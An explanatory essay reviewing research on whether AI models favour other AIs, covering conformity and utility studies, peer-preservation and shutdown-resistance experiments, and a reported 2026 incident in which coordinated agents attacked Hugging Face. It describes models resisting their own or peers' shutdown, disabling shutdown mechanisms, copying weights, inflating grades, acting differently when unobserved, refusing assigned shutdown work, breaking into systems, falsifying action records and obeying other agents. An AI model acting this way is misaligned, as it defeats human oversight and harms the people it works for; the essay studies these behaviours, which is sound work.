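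Soffer and colleagues also labelled the other participants as "safety-aligned" or not. Conformity rose to 19.6% when the majority was labelled aligned and fell to 6.2% when it wasn't, so this label had more effect than whether the others were machines.

They then asked the models to reason step by step before answering. The starting rate fell to 6.7%, and knowing whether the majority were AIs or humans no longer made a significant difference. Small effects remained only for the colours. The researchers warn that companies may still skip the reasoning to save money, and the bias would then persist.

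Some of the findings have no simple explanation. In Asch's experiments, conformity fell from about 32% to 5.5% when one other person gave the right answer. But when a lone member of the other group gave the right answer, the models conformed more to their own group, with conformity rising to 21.4% on average across the three divisions. This effect was weakest when the outsider was human.

### Trading lives

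The most alarming claim about AI preferences comes from a different method. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They used these choices to estimate how much each model valued each outcome. The estimates for GPT-4o correctly predicted 92% of the choices that the researchers had held back, compared with about 50% when the same procedure was applied to random answers.

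They then compared quantities of different goods. If a model's value for *N* units of some good *X* follows the curve

*U* = *a* ln(*N*) + *b*

the researchers can work out how many units of one good the model would trade for another. By this method, GPT-4o valued about ten American lives as much as one Japanese life. When the goods were years of healthy life for particular individuals, it put its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some people.

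Such numbers can look extreme because a modest preference produces a large exchange rate when the model hardly distinguishes between saving ten people and saving a hundred. Suppose two goods have the same *a*, and the model values one unit of the first more than one unit of the second by an amount *d*. The exchange rate is then e^(*d*/*a*). With *d* = 0.7 and *a* = 0.7, one unit of the first good is worth about 2.7 of the second. If *a* is only 0.3, meaning that the model is less sensitive to how many people are involved, the same preference gives a rate of about 10. Halving the preference then cuts the rate to about 3.

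A small change in the question can greatly change the answer. The original wording asked which state of the world the model preferred, without saying that choosing one outcome would prevent the other. One critic reran part of the experiment, spelling out who would die under each option. In this rerun, the change lowered GPT-4o's rate from about six American lives for one Japanese life to less than two. One of the study's researchers replied that the original wording was deliberate, because they wanted to know how models judged the state of the world that each outcome implied. He also said that letting models reason first brings the rates much closer to one to one.

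The same critic noted that the question about the model's "own wellbeing" had offered the extra years of life to "you". In a smaller test on GPT-4o-mini, the model valued the years most when they went to "you", far less when "you" was described as an AI assistant, and far less again when they went to an AI assistant that wasn't "you". If the full-size model behaves similarly, the apparent selfishness may come partly from the word "you", which refers to a human reader in nearly everything the model has read. Describing the recipient as an AI also made the model value the years less, which is the opposite of what a preference for AIs would predict.

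Other researchers have questioned whether these values belong to the model. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that models rank countries differently depending on the context a developer deploys them in. If the order can change, an exchange rate measured in one context is a poor guide to the rate in another.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested this more directly by offering models outcomes they had earlier said they preferred, in return for good work. None of the models reliably did better work for the outcomes it ranked higher, even when the difference in ranking was large. They were capable of better work, since changing the prompt easily improved the results. This suggests that models may not care very much about the differences between the outcomes they rank.

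Mazeika and colleagues found evidence that the preferences models show when choosing between options also appear in their answers to open questions. When asked, for example, which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option they had ranked highest more than 60% of the time. But naming a painting requires no sacrifice from the model, and a model can state a preference consistently without working towards it.

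The researchers also ran a preliminary test related to kinship. They wrote outcomes in which an AI makes copies of itself or of similar AIs, and scored each by multiplying the new AIs' similarity by how much they would replicate, much as Hamilton's rule multiplies *r* by *b*. The models' preferences correlated moderately with these scores, and for some models the correlation was above 50%. This is the closest the study comes to finding a wish to spread one's own kind. But the AIs resemble the model in their values too, so the result could equally reflect a preference for those values to survive. Like the exchange rates, it also comes from forced choices between imaginary outcomes.

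### How much evidence is left for loyalty to AIs

A shared taste in prose is enough to explain Laurito and colleagues' results and most of Xu and colleagues'. In the word games and safety ratings, models strongly favoured the model named as themselves, which sets models against one another. The remaining evidence for loyalty to AIs in general is a 4-point rise in conformity and GPT-4o's statements that value other AIs above some people. The rise disappeared with reasoning and may have reflected trust in other AIs' knowledge, and GPT-4o's statements were obtained with a method sensitive to wording. The allocation task is evidence against such loyalty, because agents that knew they were dealing with people didn't favour AIs at all.

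That is weak evidence, and the preference for AI-written text doesn't strengthen it. The distinction also affects which fixes would work. If a recruiter model likes a certain style, an employer can add judges with other preferences. If a model favours its own name, the employer can leave the name out. Neither step would help much against a model that cared about AIs as a group, because it could look for other signs of who was an AI.

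These results may not hold for newer models, since most of the evidence comes from GPT-4o and models of its generation or earlier. Models that reason before they answer may show less of the reflexive group bias, if Soffer and colleagues' findings carry over. But newer models may also have a firmer self-concept, and in the word games a model showed no preference for its name until it could identify which name was its own. If training led a model to identify mainly as an AI and only secondarily as Claude or Gemini, the same preference could extend to AIs in general. Hao and Ho showed that a little fine-tuning can change what "I" refers to, but nobody has yet combined that fine-tuning with the word games.

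In all of these tests, the stakes were also low for the favoured AIs, which could gain a sale, some points or a better rating. None of the tests covered peer-preservation, in which a model disobeys its instructions in order to prevent another model from being shut down or deleted.

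## Do models protect other AIs more than they protect people?

In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) tested whether models protect other AIs. They gave eight leading models six tasks that a model could do properly only by causing another model's shutdown. In every task, the model works for a fictional company called OpenBrain. Some tasks ask it to grade another AI agent, and company documents explain that OpenBrain will shut down any agent whose grade is too low. The agent's work is so poor that an honest grade would lead to its shutdown. Other tasks ask the model to clear out a server that the company is about to retire, which holds the other agent's weights. Nobody tells the model to protect the other agent.

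### A record of trust

The model learns about the other agent, which the researchers call its peer, from a summary of 47 rounds of games that the two have supposedly played over the past four weeks. In these games, players can cooperate or exploit each other, much like the two copies choosing in separate rooms. Potter and her team wrote three versions of the summary.

| Peer's record | Trust score out of 10 | Prisoner's dilemma rounds in which both cooperated |
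|---|---|---|
| Good | 9.5 | 14 of 15 |
| Middling | 5.2 | 7 of 15 |
| Bad | 2.1 | 2 of 15 |

*Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, the team's follow-up paper, explains in its supplement that it uses games because they are unrelated to the assigned work. This makes it less likely that the model protects its peer because it expects to need the peer later. The model hasn't actually played any games, and its whole relationship with the peer consists of roughly one page of text.

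The peer also shares the model's name, so a Gemini model called "Gemini Agent 1" learns about "Gemini Agent 2". The basic experiment therefore can't show whether a model is loyal to AIs in general, loyal to its own model family, or trying to preserve something it regards as itself.

### What the models did

All eight models protected their peers at least sometimes. Potter and colleagues sorted the misbehaviour into four kinds: giving the peer a better mark than it deserved, disabling the company's shutdown mechanism, following the rules only when people seemed to be watching, and copying the peer's weights to another server.

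Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that Google's Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for a trusted peer in 99.7% of trials. It did so in about 15% of trials for a peer it didn't regard as a partner, according to Rambler's *ИИ-модели без команды начали защищать друг друга от отключения*, a Russian news report. Gemini 3 Pro copied a trusted peer's weights in up to 97% of trials. According to Gizmodo's *LLMs Will Protect Each Other if Threatened, Study Finds*, the Chinese model GLM 4.7 inflated peers' marks most consistently. The first version of the study covered seven of the eight models, and all seven gave some protection even to peers with a bad record.

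The percentages measure different things. For inflated marks, the researchers subtract the rate at which a model passes the same failing work when no one has mentioned a shutdown, which removes the effect of careless or generous marking. If a model passed a failing peer in 30% of runs with the shutdown rule and in 10% without it, it would score 20 points. For disabled shutdown mechanisms and copied weights, however, the researchers count how often each occurred and test whether the rate is above zero. A model that backs up every large file before deleting it would therefore count as protecting its peer. The difference between a model's rates for peers with good and bad records is better evidence, because the file and the instructions are the same in both cases. For Gemini 3 Flash, that difference was about 85 points.

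The Claude models more often refused openly. Claude Haiku 4.5 told the user that shutting down its peer would be "unethical" and "harmful", argued that the peer deserved an appeal, and sometimes tried to talk the user out of it. Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the research, told Kahn that she didn't know why Claude behaved differently. Kahn notes that Claude's constitution tells it not to help harm others, apparently meaning people, and that Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of models it has retired. Claude could have concluded from this that deleting a model is serious, though the constitution doesn't tell it to protect other AIs.

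An open refusal is much easier to deal with than a false report, because the user knows the job hasn't been done and can give it to someone else. But it still interferes with oversight if a company relies on the model to carry out shutdowns.

### Resisting one's own shutdown

Having a peer also changed how some models treated their own shutdown. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its shutdown mechanism 31% of the time on average with a peer and 1% of the time without one. Gemini 3 Flash reasoned that if the company shut it down, its peer would "lose its partner".

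Researchers had already found that models sometimes resist their own shutdown. Schlatter and colleagues ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models for *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*. Each model answered a series of simple questions and learned partway through that asking for the next one would run a script that shut it down. If it still managed to answer later questions, the researchers counted it as resisting. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes did so.

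Their behaviour depended on how strongly and clearly the instruction told them to allow the shutdown, and on where it appeared. Models obeyed it less often when it was in the system prompt, where developers write standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. This would surprise anyone who expects models to prioritise the developer's instructions.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that most of the results for twelve of the thirteen models are evidence against widespread resistance. It also distinguishes the claim that some current systems resist in some situations from the much stronger claim that future systems will resist when doing so would lead to an existential catastrophe. The experiment supports the first claim, but establishing the second would take considerably more argument.

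This kind of resistance may come from a learned habit of finishing tasks rather than a wish to survive. A commenter on the forum post *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* suggests that these models behave as if they were still in training and a hidden grader would score the result. On this account, they have learned that finishing the task earns reward, so they finish it even when told to stop. An agent with this habit would resist a shutdown partway through its questions but not after the last one.

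Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* arranges such findings into three stages. A model first protects its own preferences during training, then uses blackmail or espionage when someone threatens to replace it, and finally protects other models. The stages help organise the experiments, but they may not share a cause. Resisting shutdown in Schlatter and colleagues' experiment lets the model finish its task, whereas protecting a peer in Potter's makes the model fail its task, which was to mark honestly or clear the server. An urge to finish the task would therefore lead a model not to protect its peer, so peer-preservation needs some other explanation.

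### Replacing the peer with a person

The experiments so far show that models protect AIs, but not whether they protect AIs more than people. When Kahn interviewed Song, her team hadn't yet studied whether models would protect a human employee in the same way. *Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication published on the forum LessWrong in 2026, made that comparison. It kept the record of past dealings but replaced the AI peer with a human colleague, whom the company would fire if the model gave them a low mark.

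The four models tested gave people about as much undeserved protection as they gave AIs, with no significant difference in any model. A separate model read the reports and correctly identified whether the subject was a person or an AI in at least 95.7% of cases, so the tested models hadn't simply overlooked the change.

The strength of this evidence depends on the number of runs, and the replication reports two different numbers. Its main text gives 50 runs for each combination of model, task and record, but a table in its appendix lists 100 for the replication and 50 for the original study. The main text repeats the figure of 50 in discussing the results, so the table's two columns may have been swapped.

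Suppose a model's true rates of protection were 50% for AIs and 40% for people. With 50 runs of each, the difference would be statistically significant only about one time in six. With 100 of each, it would be significant about three times in ten. Pooling several tasks would improve the odds. The result is therefore good evidence against a preference for AIs anywhere near as large as the 85-point gap between good and bad records for Gemini 3 Flash, but a preference of 5 or 10 points could have gone unnoticed.

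Being fired is also less final than being shut down. If the models cared equally about AIs and people, we might expect them to work harder to prevent a permanent shutdown than the loss of a job. So if they protect both equally, they may care a little more about people. Or they may not consider the size of the harm, and just give good marks to colleagues they like.

The replicators also reran the original experiment on five models. In most of the tasks, a better record again led to more protection. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, but those for Gemini 3 Flash were more than 20 points off. Potter's team told the replicators that it had since rerun Gemini 3 Flash with its own setup unchanged, and its new results also differed from the published ones. Google may have altered the model behind its public interface, but nobody outside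 the company can check. The 99.7% figure comes from this model, so it is the riskiest figure to quote as a fact about AI in general.

In the replication, longer reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash protect peers more, but it made GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 protect them less. Among Qwen models with between 2 billion and 397 billion weights, the smaller ones were generally more protective, though protectiveness didn't fall with every increase in size. We would expect the opposite if peer-preservation were a strategy that models discover as they become more capable.

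They also tested a small open model, OLMo-3-7B, at three stages of post-training. It copied weights less often as training went on (from 9.1 points to 2.8), so a developer who tested only for that would have thought the training was working. But the rate at which it misbehaved only when it thought nobody was watching rose from 0.7 points to 5.0, and the total of its rates across the four kinds of misbehaviour barely changed (16.3, 17.5 and 15.1 points).

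### A peer's weights or a colleague's files

The human version of the replication was about marks, because a person has no weights to copy. The original team's follow-up put an AI and a person in direct competition. The model has to clear a server that holds its peer's weights and a file that matters to a human colleague, Sarah Chen, but a second server has room for only one of them. In the model's memory, the peer and Chen have the same record of 47 rounds and a trust score of 9.5.

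In one version of the test, Chen's file is the dataset for her current research. In the other two, it is her personal paperwork, including visa, tax and benefits documents. The researchers added the third version because some models had avoided the dilemma by moving company files to make room for both. In another run, Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to delete an archive of customer records that the company was keeping for legal reasons.

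A model that nearly always saved the weights would be favoring an AI over a person it had equal reason to trust, but it might still value the two equally, because the AI has more to lose. Chen can apply for new copies of her tax documents, whereas an agent can't be restored once its only weights are gone. The research dataset is a fairer comparison, since she could lose years of work with it.

The follow-up has other controls for the original study's weaknesses. One replaces the peer's weights with a database of customer transactions, a slightly larger and more recent file, and states that the company no longer needs it. If models rescued the database as often as they rescued the weights, they would be showing a reluctance to destroy valuable data rather than a tendency to protect other AIs.

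Another control changes the peer's name. Models called Gemini or Claude meet a peer from their own family, a peer from a rival company, a Llama agent, or an agent from an invented family called Alpha. Protection should fall for the last three if it depends on the shared name, and hold for all four if it comes from loyalty to all AIs. The difference matters to a company that wants one AI to supervise another, because buying the supervisor from a different developer would avoid family loyalty but not loyalty to all AIs.

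The team also wrote a version with explicit orders, such as an instruction not to move any files between servers. The original wording of one task required the model to delete files to free up space but didn't forbid copying them elsewhere first, so a careful employee might well have made a backup.

### Loyalty, gratitude or reluctance to harm

Suppose a model protects its peer because of one simple motive. We can compare what each motive predicts with what the experiments found.

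| Motive | Peer with a bad record | Peer with a good record | Person with the same record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty to AIs | Protects | Protects about as much | Protects less |
| Returning favours | Doesn't protect | Protects | Protects as much |
| Reluctance to harm anyone | Protects | Protects about as much | Protects as much |
| What the experiments found | Some protection | More protection | No significant difference |

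None of the three explanations fits all the findings alone. Reluctance to harm would explain why even uncooperative peers got some protection, and a habit of returning favours would explain why trusted ones got more. Together, these two account for all three findings without a preference for AIs. Loyalty to AIs predicts the wrong result for people, unless it was too weak for the replication to detect. The allocation tests also suggest no such loyalty, since agents there didn't favour AIs over recipients they knew to be human.

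The games are over and the peer cannot repay the model, so the model gains nothing by being loyal. If it is returning a favour, it probably learned to do so from human writing.

Rogelberg (2026), in *The AI kill switch just got harder to find*, quotes Song's team as suggesting similar possibilities: "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents", or perhaps something like AI solidarity. The replication gives more support to the first. Its authors worry that models may be too ready to treat other agents as having moral standing.

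A study by researchers at the universities of Stuttgart and Oxford also fits the idea of reluctance to harm. According to AOinform's *Искусственный интеллект выступил против отключения других ИИ-агентов* (2026), a Russian-language report relaying the German newspaper Bild, the researchers asked agents to supervise another system and shut it down if necessary. In 38.3% of cases, the agents tried to prevent the shutdown. One compared the shutdown to killing if the other system would lose its memory or identity. Agents resisted more often when the shutdown looked more final, which suggests that they were responding to the harm rather than just confused about the task. Resistance was also more common when more agents took part. The researchers think the agents were reproducing behaviour and arguments from their training data.

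Reluctance to harm is a better trait than loyalty to machines, but it can still distort evaluations. A company that uses an AI to review its staff could get flattering reports about employees the AI has worked well with. A company that uses one AI to check another could miss the failures it most needs to find. Explaining that dishonest marks hurt other people might help in both cases, since a model that inflates marks out of kindness may accept that argument.

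### Prompts, stories and suspicion of a test

Other explanations attribute the behavior more to the experiment than to the model. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that models' blackmail and sabotage in earlier shutdown tests came mostly from prompts that stressed how important it was to achieve a goal. Kahn reports that the risk of blackmail and sabotage fell to almost nothing without such language, and that companies hardly ever use it in real prompts. Song told him that her team's prompts didn't include it.

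That seems right, but the prompts did encourage independence. A standard ending told the model to make a coherent plan and keep working without asking for clarification, and said that it didn't need permission to complete the task. The follow-up includes a version without this passage, whose wording the team describes as "agency-eliciting". A model that might otherwise have asked the user "Do you really want me to delete this?" had to settle the conflict alone.

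Models may also have treated the memory file as an instruction. In one run printed in the supplement, Gemini 3.1 Pro was using Gemini CLI, a Google tool that lets a model operate a computer through typed commands and automatically gives it the contents of a memory file. The model saved its peer's weights and then told the user so, citing the trust score. It described the memory file as a "foundational mandate". The model may have believed it was doing what the company wanted, because it had read a page about how well the two agents got on and could reasonably suppose that the page was meant to affect its behavior.

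Confusion is a poor explanation for some other models' behaviour, though. In 99% of the cases where Kimi K2.5 misbehaved, it acknowledged in its written reasoning that its actions conflicted with its instructions and gave a justification. The replicators found that Kimi K3, a later model from the same company, tended to give more reasons for protecting the peer when it reasoned for longer. The model may have been persuading itself, or it may have had more room to explain a choice it would have made anyway.

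A model might also be role-playing, because the setup resembles fiction, with a trusted friend, a heartless company and a deadline. Kutasov and colleagues suspected something similar was behind Claude's blackmail. OpenBrain is also the company in *AI 2027* whose AIs deceive their makers, so models trained on text about that scenario could associate the name with disloyal machines. The follow-up therefore includes a version with real developers' names, in which Anthropic employs the Claude models and OpenAI employs GPT 5.2.

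Role-play is hard to rule out, because a model playing a part can do anything the part requires. It could explain why a model tries harder to preserve itself when it has a peer, since two friends in danger make a better story than one. It doesn't explain as well why human employees got the same protection, unless the model was playing a loyal colleague in both cases. If so, the character it played didn't favor AIs over people.

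Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) reports that critics also suspect the models knew they were in an experiment. In the follow-up's tests with Gemini CLI and a similar tool, the researchers used a fake weights file to avoid the cost of storing real weights. In 16 of about 400 runs, the agents looked inside and found that the file was almost entirely zeros, and in two of those they also discovered the program that was faking its size. The team saw no major change in behaviour. But a model can suspect a test without inspecting any files, and OpenAI's comparison found that models respected warnings less often in tests than in real use, so the rates in these experiments may be too high.

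*The Law of Stop* (2026), a review of the legal and technical problems of interrupting AI agents, makes the related point that nobody knows how often such behaviour occurs outside experiments. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has come closest to measuring this. Rogelberg reports that it examined 180,000 transcripts of people using AI systems between October 2025 and March 2026 and found 698 in which the AI acted against the user's intentions or behaved deceptively. That is about 0.4%, but the count includes every kind of misbehaviour, so it doesn't show how often an AI protects another AI.

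Yujin Potter, the study's first author, has complained that people misread it. "We never argued the model has genuine peer-preservation motivation," she wrote on X. Her team uses "peer-preservation" to describe what a model does. The possible causes listed in the paper include role-play, patterns in the training data, an overgeneralised idea of harm and a real motive. Song says the practical consequences are the same whatever the cause. That is true for a company that has just received a false report, but the cause matters to a developer trying to prevent the next one, because rewriting a prompt would fix some causes and not others.

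### Newer models and their own families

The models in Potter's study are already old by the standards of late 2026, and attitudes to shutdown can change between generations. Fiora Starlight (2026) wrote *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* on behalf of Anima Labs, a research group that objects to how companies retire models. The group's data suggest that older Claude models were strongly averse to their own retirement and that newer ones are much less so. Starlight suspects that the newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with their developers. A simpler possibility is that developers have trained them to talk about retirement more calmly.

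Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested five more recent models from different companies, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They put each model in seven settings with other AIs and looked for signs that it cared about the others' welfare for its own sake. Opus 4.8 showed the most. It was the most likely to comfort an AI assistant that expressed distress and, when designing experiments on other models, to give them a way to leave. It helped more when it had to give up less to help, and when the other AI was larger or seemed more distressed.

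Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also showed more concern for models from their own family than for others. This is the best evidence so far of something like in-group preference in how a model treats other AIs, but, as in the word games, the favoured group excludes models from other companies. Cassel and colleagues say they measured only apparent concern, because a model may help for some other reason. They think such concern could make misaligned agents more likely to work together. They mention the agents that cooperated in the attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, but say it is unclear whether concern for one another played a part.

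## What does the Hugging Face attack of July 2026 show about loyalty among AIs?

The attack that Cassel and colleagues mention took place while OpenAI was testing how well its agents could break into software. No one had set it up to study how AIs treat each other, so it avoids the suspicion, common with laboratory tests, that the model may be playing along with a story. But it also had no controls, so the agents' motives are harder to establish.

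Two accounts of the attack appeared on 26 August 2026. OpenAI wrote one. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the other, written by three outside researchers whom OpenAI had let investigate. Two were from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research.

### How 1,200 agents came to work together

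OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden string of characters. OpenAI intended most of the agents to work alone. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and some of these were probably impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat and noticed traces of one another in a service they shared. One left a request for help where others could see it, and within a few hours more than 50 agents were exchanging messages.

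Over about five days, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack that broke into Hugging Face's systems and took private data. In a separate project, some agents on the board learned to falsify parts of the records of their own actions.

About 95% of the agents were instances of one research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and work with other agents. The rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. The agents on the board weren't a fair sample of those in the test, most of which never found it. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so it mostly attracted agents that were already stuck and looking for a way around the rules.

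Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct string for any task. But they had read the research paper describing the test, and concluded that a second AI model would read the record of their work and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have submitted the string on the first day and passed. Instead, they spent days trying to learn how the imagined check worked and how to fool it, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues, but none of this raised their scores.

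### What the agents wrote about one another

Many agents were excited to find others. "We've found other agents!" one wrote in its private reasoning. They called the group a "collective" or a "swarm" and its members "peers", and some wrote that they were sharing a discovery to help their peers, though sharing it did nothing for their own task. Wijk and colleagues didn't notice agents using others' work without contributing anything. When the agent that had started the board met a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget, it gave the newcomer its notes. The newcomer then assigned work to hundreds of other agents.

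Gizmodo quotes the AI safety researcher Alex Mallen as "surprised by the degree of altruism between these agents". But the quotations can make the agents sound more united than they were, because a single agent often calls itself "we". When one agent wrote of giving up "our chance" for the team, it meant its own chance. Not every "we" in these records is a sign of solidarity, and the same is true of the "We are" sentences that Hu and colleagues collected.

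Wijk and colleagues used an AI to sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Each agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
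| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping peers, strengthening the group or returning favours | 21 |

At least 18 of the 21 agents in the last row must also have wanted to learn about the scorer, because only three of the 100 agents didn't. When the AI picked one main motive for each agent, it chose learning about the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. Helping peers was therefore a common additional reason for joining but rarely the main one. The researchers had no time to check the sorting closely, so the figures are rough.

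### A shared interest in passing

The simplest explanation is that the agents cooperated because they were all trying to pass the same test. A trick that fooled the scorer on one task would work on the others, so an agent could benefit from helping agents with other tasks. Eric Wallace, who works on alignment at OpenAI, gave a similar explanation at a security conference, saying that agents with different tasks reasoned that helping the group could save everyone time (SC Media, *OpenAI reveals agents planned 'collective attacks' via secret 'message board'*, 2026).

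This accounts for most of the table, but it doesn't explain help that an agent couldn't benefit from. The agents could observe the scoring only after submitting an answer, and OpenAI shut each agent down when it submitted. Some therefore volunteered for experiments that would send information to the board after they were gone. One wrote that it wouldn't see the result but that setting up the experiment would be altruistic. Others volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempt. Wijk and colleagues found a few explicit trades of favours, but these were a very small part of the traffic.

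Many of the volunteers had little to lose. Agents that had already seen the answer by illegitimate means called themselves "poisoned", because they expected the scorer to disqualify them. Recruiters sought out these agents and those whose budgets were nearly spent. Such agents would need to value others' success only slightly to volunteer, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a poisoned agent has a 2% chance of passing, and an experiment would reduce this to zero but raise the chances of 300 other agents by one percentage point each. On average, the agent would give up 0.02 of a pass and the others would gain 3 passes in total. An agent that cares only about its own score should refuse, but one that values another agent's pass at more than 1/150 of its own should be willing to volunteer. If its chance of passing were 50%, it would have to value another's pass at more than 1/6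 of its own.

These sacrifices are evidence of some concern for other agents, but most of them don't show that the concern was strong. One agent that agreed to end its run early still had a very large budget left. It hesitated because it would be giving up its chance, then reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another agent invented one of these experiments and encouraged others to try it, but removed it from its own run shortly before submitting its answer, because it thought the answer was probably good enough already and the experiment might spoil it.

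### Pressure and conflict

Some of the sacrifices weren't freely offered. One agent promised to run an experiment that would almost certainly make it fail, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its word, arguing that it was already poisoned and that the result would "save hundreds". The first agent wrote that its instinct was to keep its remaining budget, but that fairness required it to go ahead. It appears to have run the experiment, though Wijk and colleagues couldn't confirm this.

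Many agents also treated messages from other agents as orders. One wrote "We should obey collective". Another recognised that running code on Hugging Face's system was unauthorised and paused. A third agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the paused agent took this as authorisation and carried on. OpenAI lists agents adopting each other's goals as one of four patterns of misalignment behind the incident. This resembles the conformity that Soffer and colleagues measured, in which models moved towards other AIs' wrong answers, though here the other agents also gave instructions and deadlines.

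The agents often got in one another's way. They ignored requests to pause, blocked one another's work, and posted under the wrong name by mistake. One found its files overwritten and suspected a reckless or malicious agent. At least 19 agents published keys for signing their messages, so that others could check who had written them. One agent considered keeping a discovery to itself until it had finished using it, in case the swarm gave it away. We would expect such precautions from a large group of strangers with a common project, but not from agents with an instinctive loyalty to one another.

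### Did the agents think of telling a person?

The investigators searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six genuine cases in which an agent considered alerting people to what other agents were doing. None of these agents did so. *The Hugging Face Incident*, a website explaining the attack, counts three agents that considered it, and Axios' news summary *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* gives the figure as "a handful".

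The AI that analysed these cases gave three main reasons why agents didn't report to a person. Some thought reporting wasn't their task. Some were running without a user, so they saw no way to reach a person and didn't look for one. Others reported to the message board as if it were the proper authority. One of them saw a private key in some logs and asked the board for urgent containment.

The agents' silence about the attack is clearer evidence that they hardly considered the people who might have wanted to know than that they were loyal to other AIs. Some readers of the investigation concluded that the agents had chosen loyalty to AIs over loyalty to people. The best evidence for this is that 1,200 agents kept quiet, including many that had written that the attack was outside their task or unethical, and even those that refused to take part. But under half a percent of the transcripts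 show an agent considering a report at all, so very few agents can have weighed people against AIs and chosen AIs. Indifference to people is dangerous too, but an agent working alone could be just as indifferent. OpenAI found agents in training that cheated in similar ways on their own, including one that took control of a computer to change the time on a post.

### Loyalty to AIs, or to the group at hand?

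The agents spent days trying to fool a scorer that they imagined was another AI model, which loyalty to AIs in general should have made them reluctant to do. When they planned to falsify their records, their written reasoning was always about this scorer. Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs that the agents wanted to hide from people, such as bland descriptions attached to malicious changes on Hugging Face. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI also reports little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers. The agents used deception to try to pass, and they directed it at whatever they thought stood in the way.

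Agents also occasionally put human interests first. One wanted to email the owner of a private dataset through a system the agents had hacked, and asked the board for consent. Another vetoed the idea because it would be unwanted contact with a real person, and the first agent dropped it. Some agents left the board because they considered the attack unethical, and at least one intervened to stop the transfer of private data. Such scruples seldom changed what agents did. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." That need not show loyalty, because the agent was following the example of others in the same position, as people in a crowd do without feeling loyal to it.

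The incident can't show whether the agents would have chosen AIs over people as partners, because no people were on the board. A human contestant stuck on the same impossible test might have received the same help. In the replication of the peer-preservation experiments, models protected human colleagues about as much as AI ones. On the board, the task was the closest thing to a sign that two agents were the same kind. Agents often named themselves after their tasks, and when they looked for an "exact duplicate" to team up with, they meant an agent with the same task. By the definitions Hao and Ho tested, this is closer to identifying with a goal than with a set of weights or with all AIs.

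Calling themselves a swarm might still have affected how the agents behaved. *When Models Identify as a Swarm* argues that the word deserves attention because how a model identifies itself matters, and people associate swarms with both collective intelligence and stupid or destructive behaviour. Hao and Ho's results make such an effect plausible, but nobody has tested whether the agents would have behaved differently if they had called themselves a team or a set of competitors.

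### Did they cooperate because they were copies?

Most of the agents shared the same weights, so each may have expected the others to reason as it did. An agent with that expectation contributes because, if it didn't, the others probably wouldn't either. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), thinks the agents behaved roughly as we would expect intelligent agents with highly correlated decisions to behave, with some recruitment and peer pressure as well.

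Of the 533 agents active on the board when the attack took off, more than 90% joined it. If exactly 90% had joined, two agents picked at random would have made the same choice about 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), which is above the two-thirds needed for cooperation to be the better choice in the earlier example of two copies in separate rooms. But unlike those copies, these agents could read what hundreds of others were doing, so their choices may have matched because they copied one another rather than because they reasoned alike in advance.

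*Liquid intelligence*, an essay on LessWrong, calls this explanation empirically weak. It concludes that models aren't more willing to cooperate with instances of themselves than with other models, citing an earlier study of games in which players contribute to a common pot and reporting similar results with GPT Sol. The essay acknowledges that the full story is more complicated. Such games are also very different from several days of shared work, so the results weaken the explanation but don't rule it out.

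### Habits from training

OpenAI attributes much of the cooperation to training. It trains its models to divide up work with other agents through an official collaboration tool. In past training runs, it found rare cases in which agents without the tool improvised ways to communicate, and training then reinforced this. During one run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but the rate of more serious cases, such as sharing data with agents on other tasks, rose sharply. OpenAI believes the habit began when models generalised from training with the tool, where working with other agents helped.

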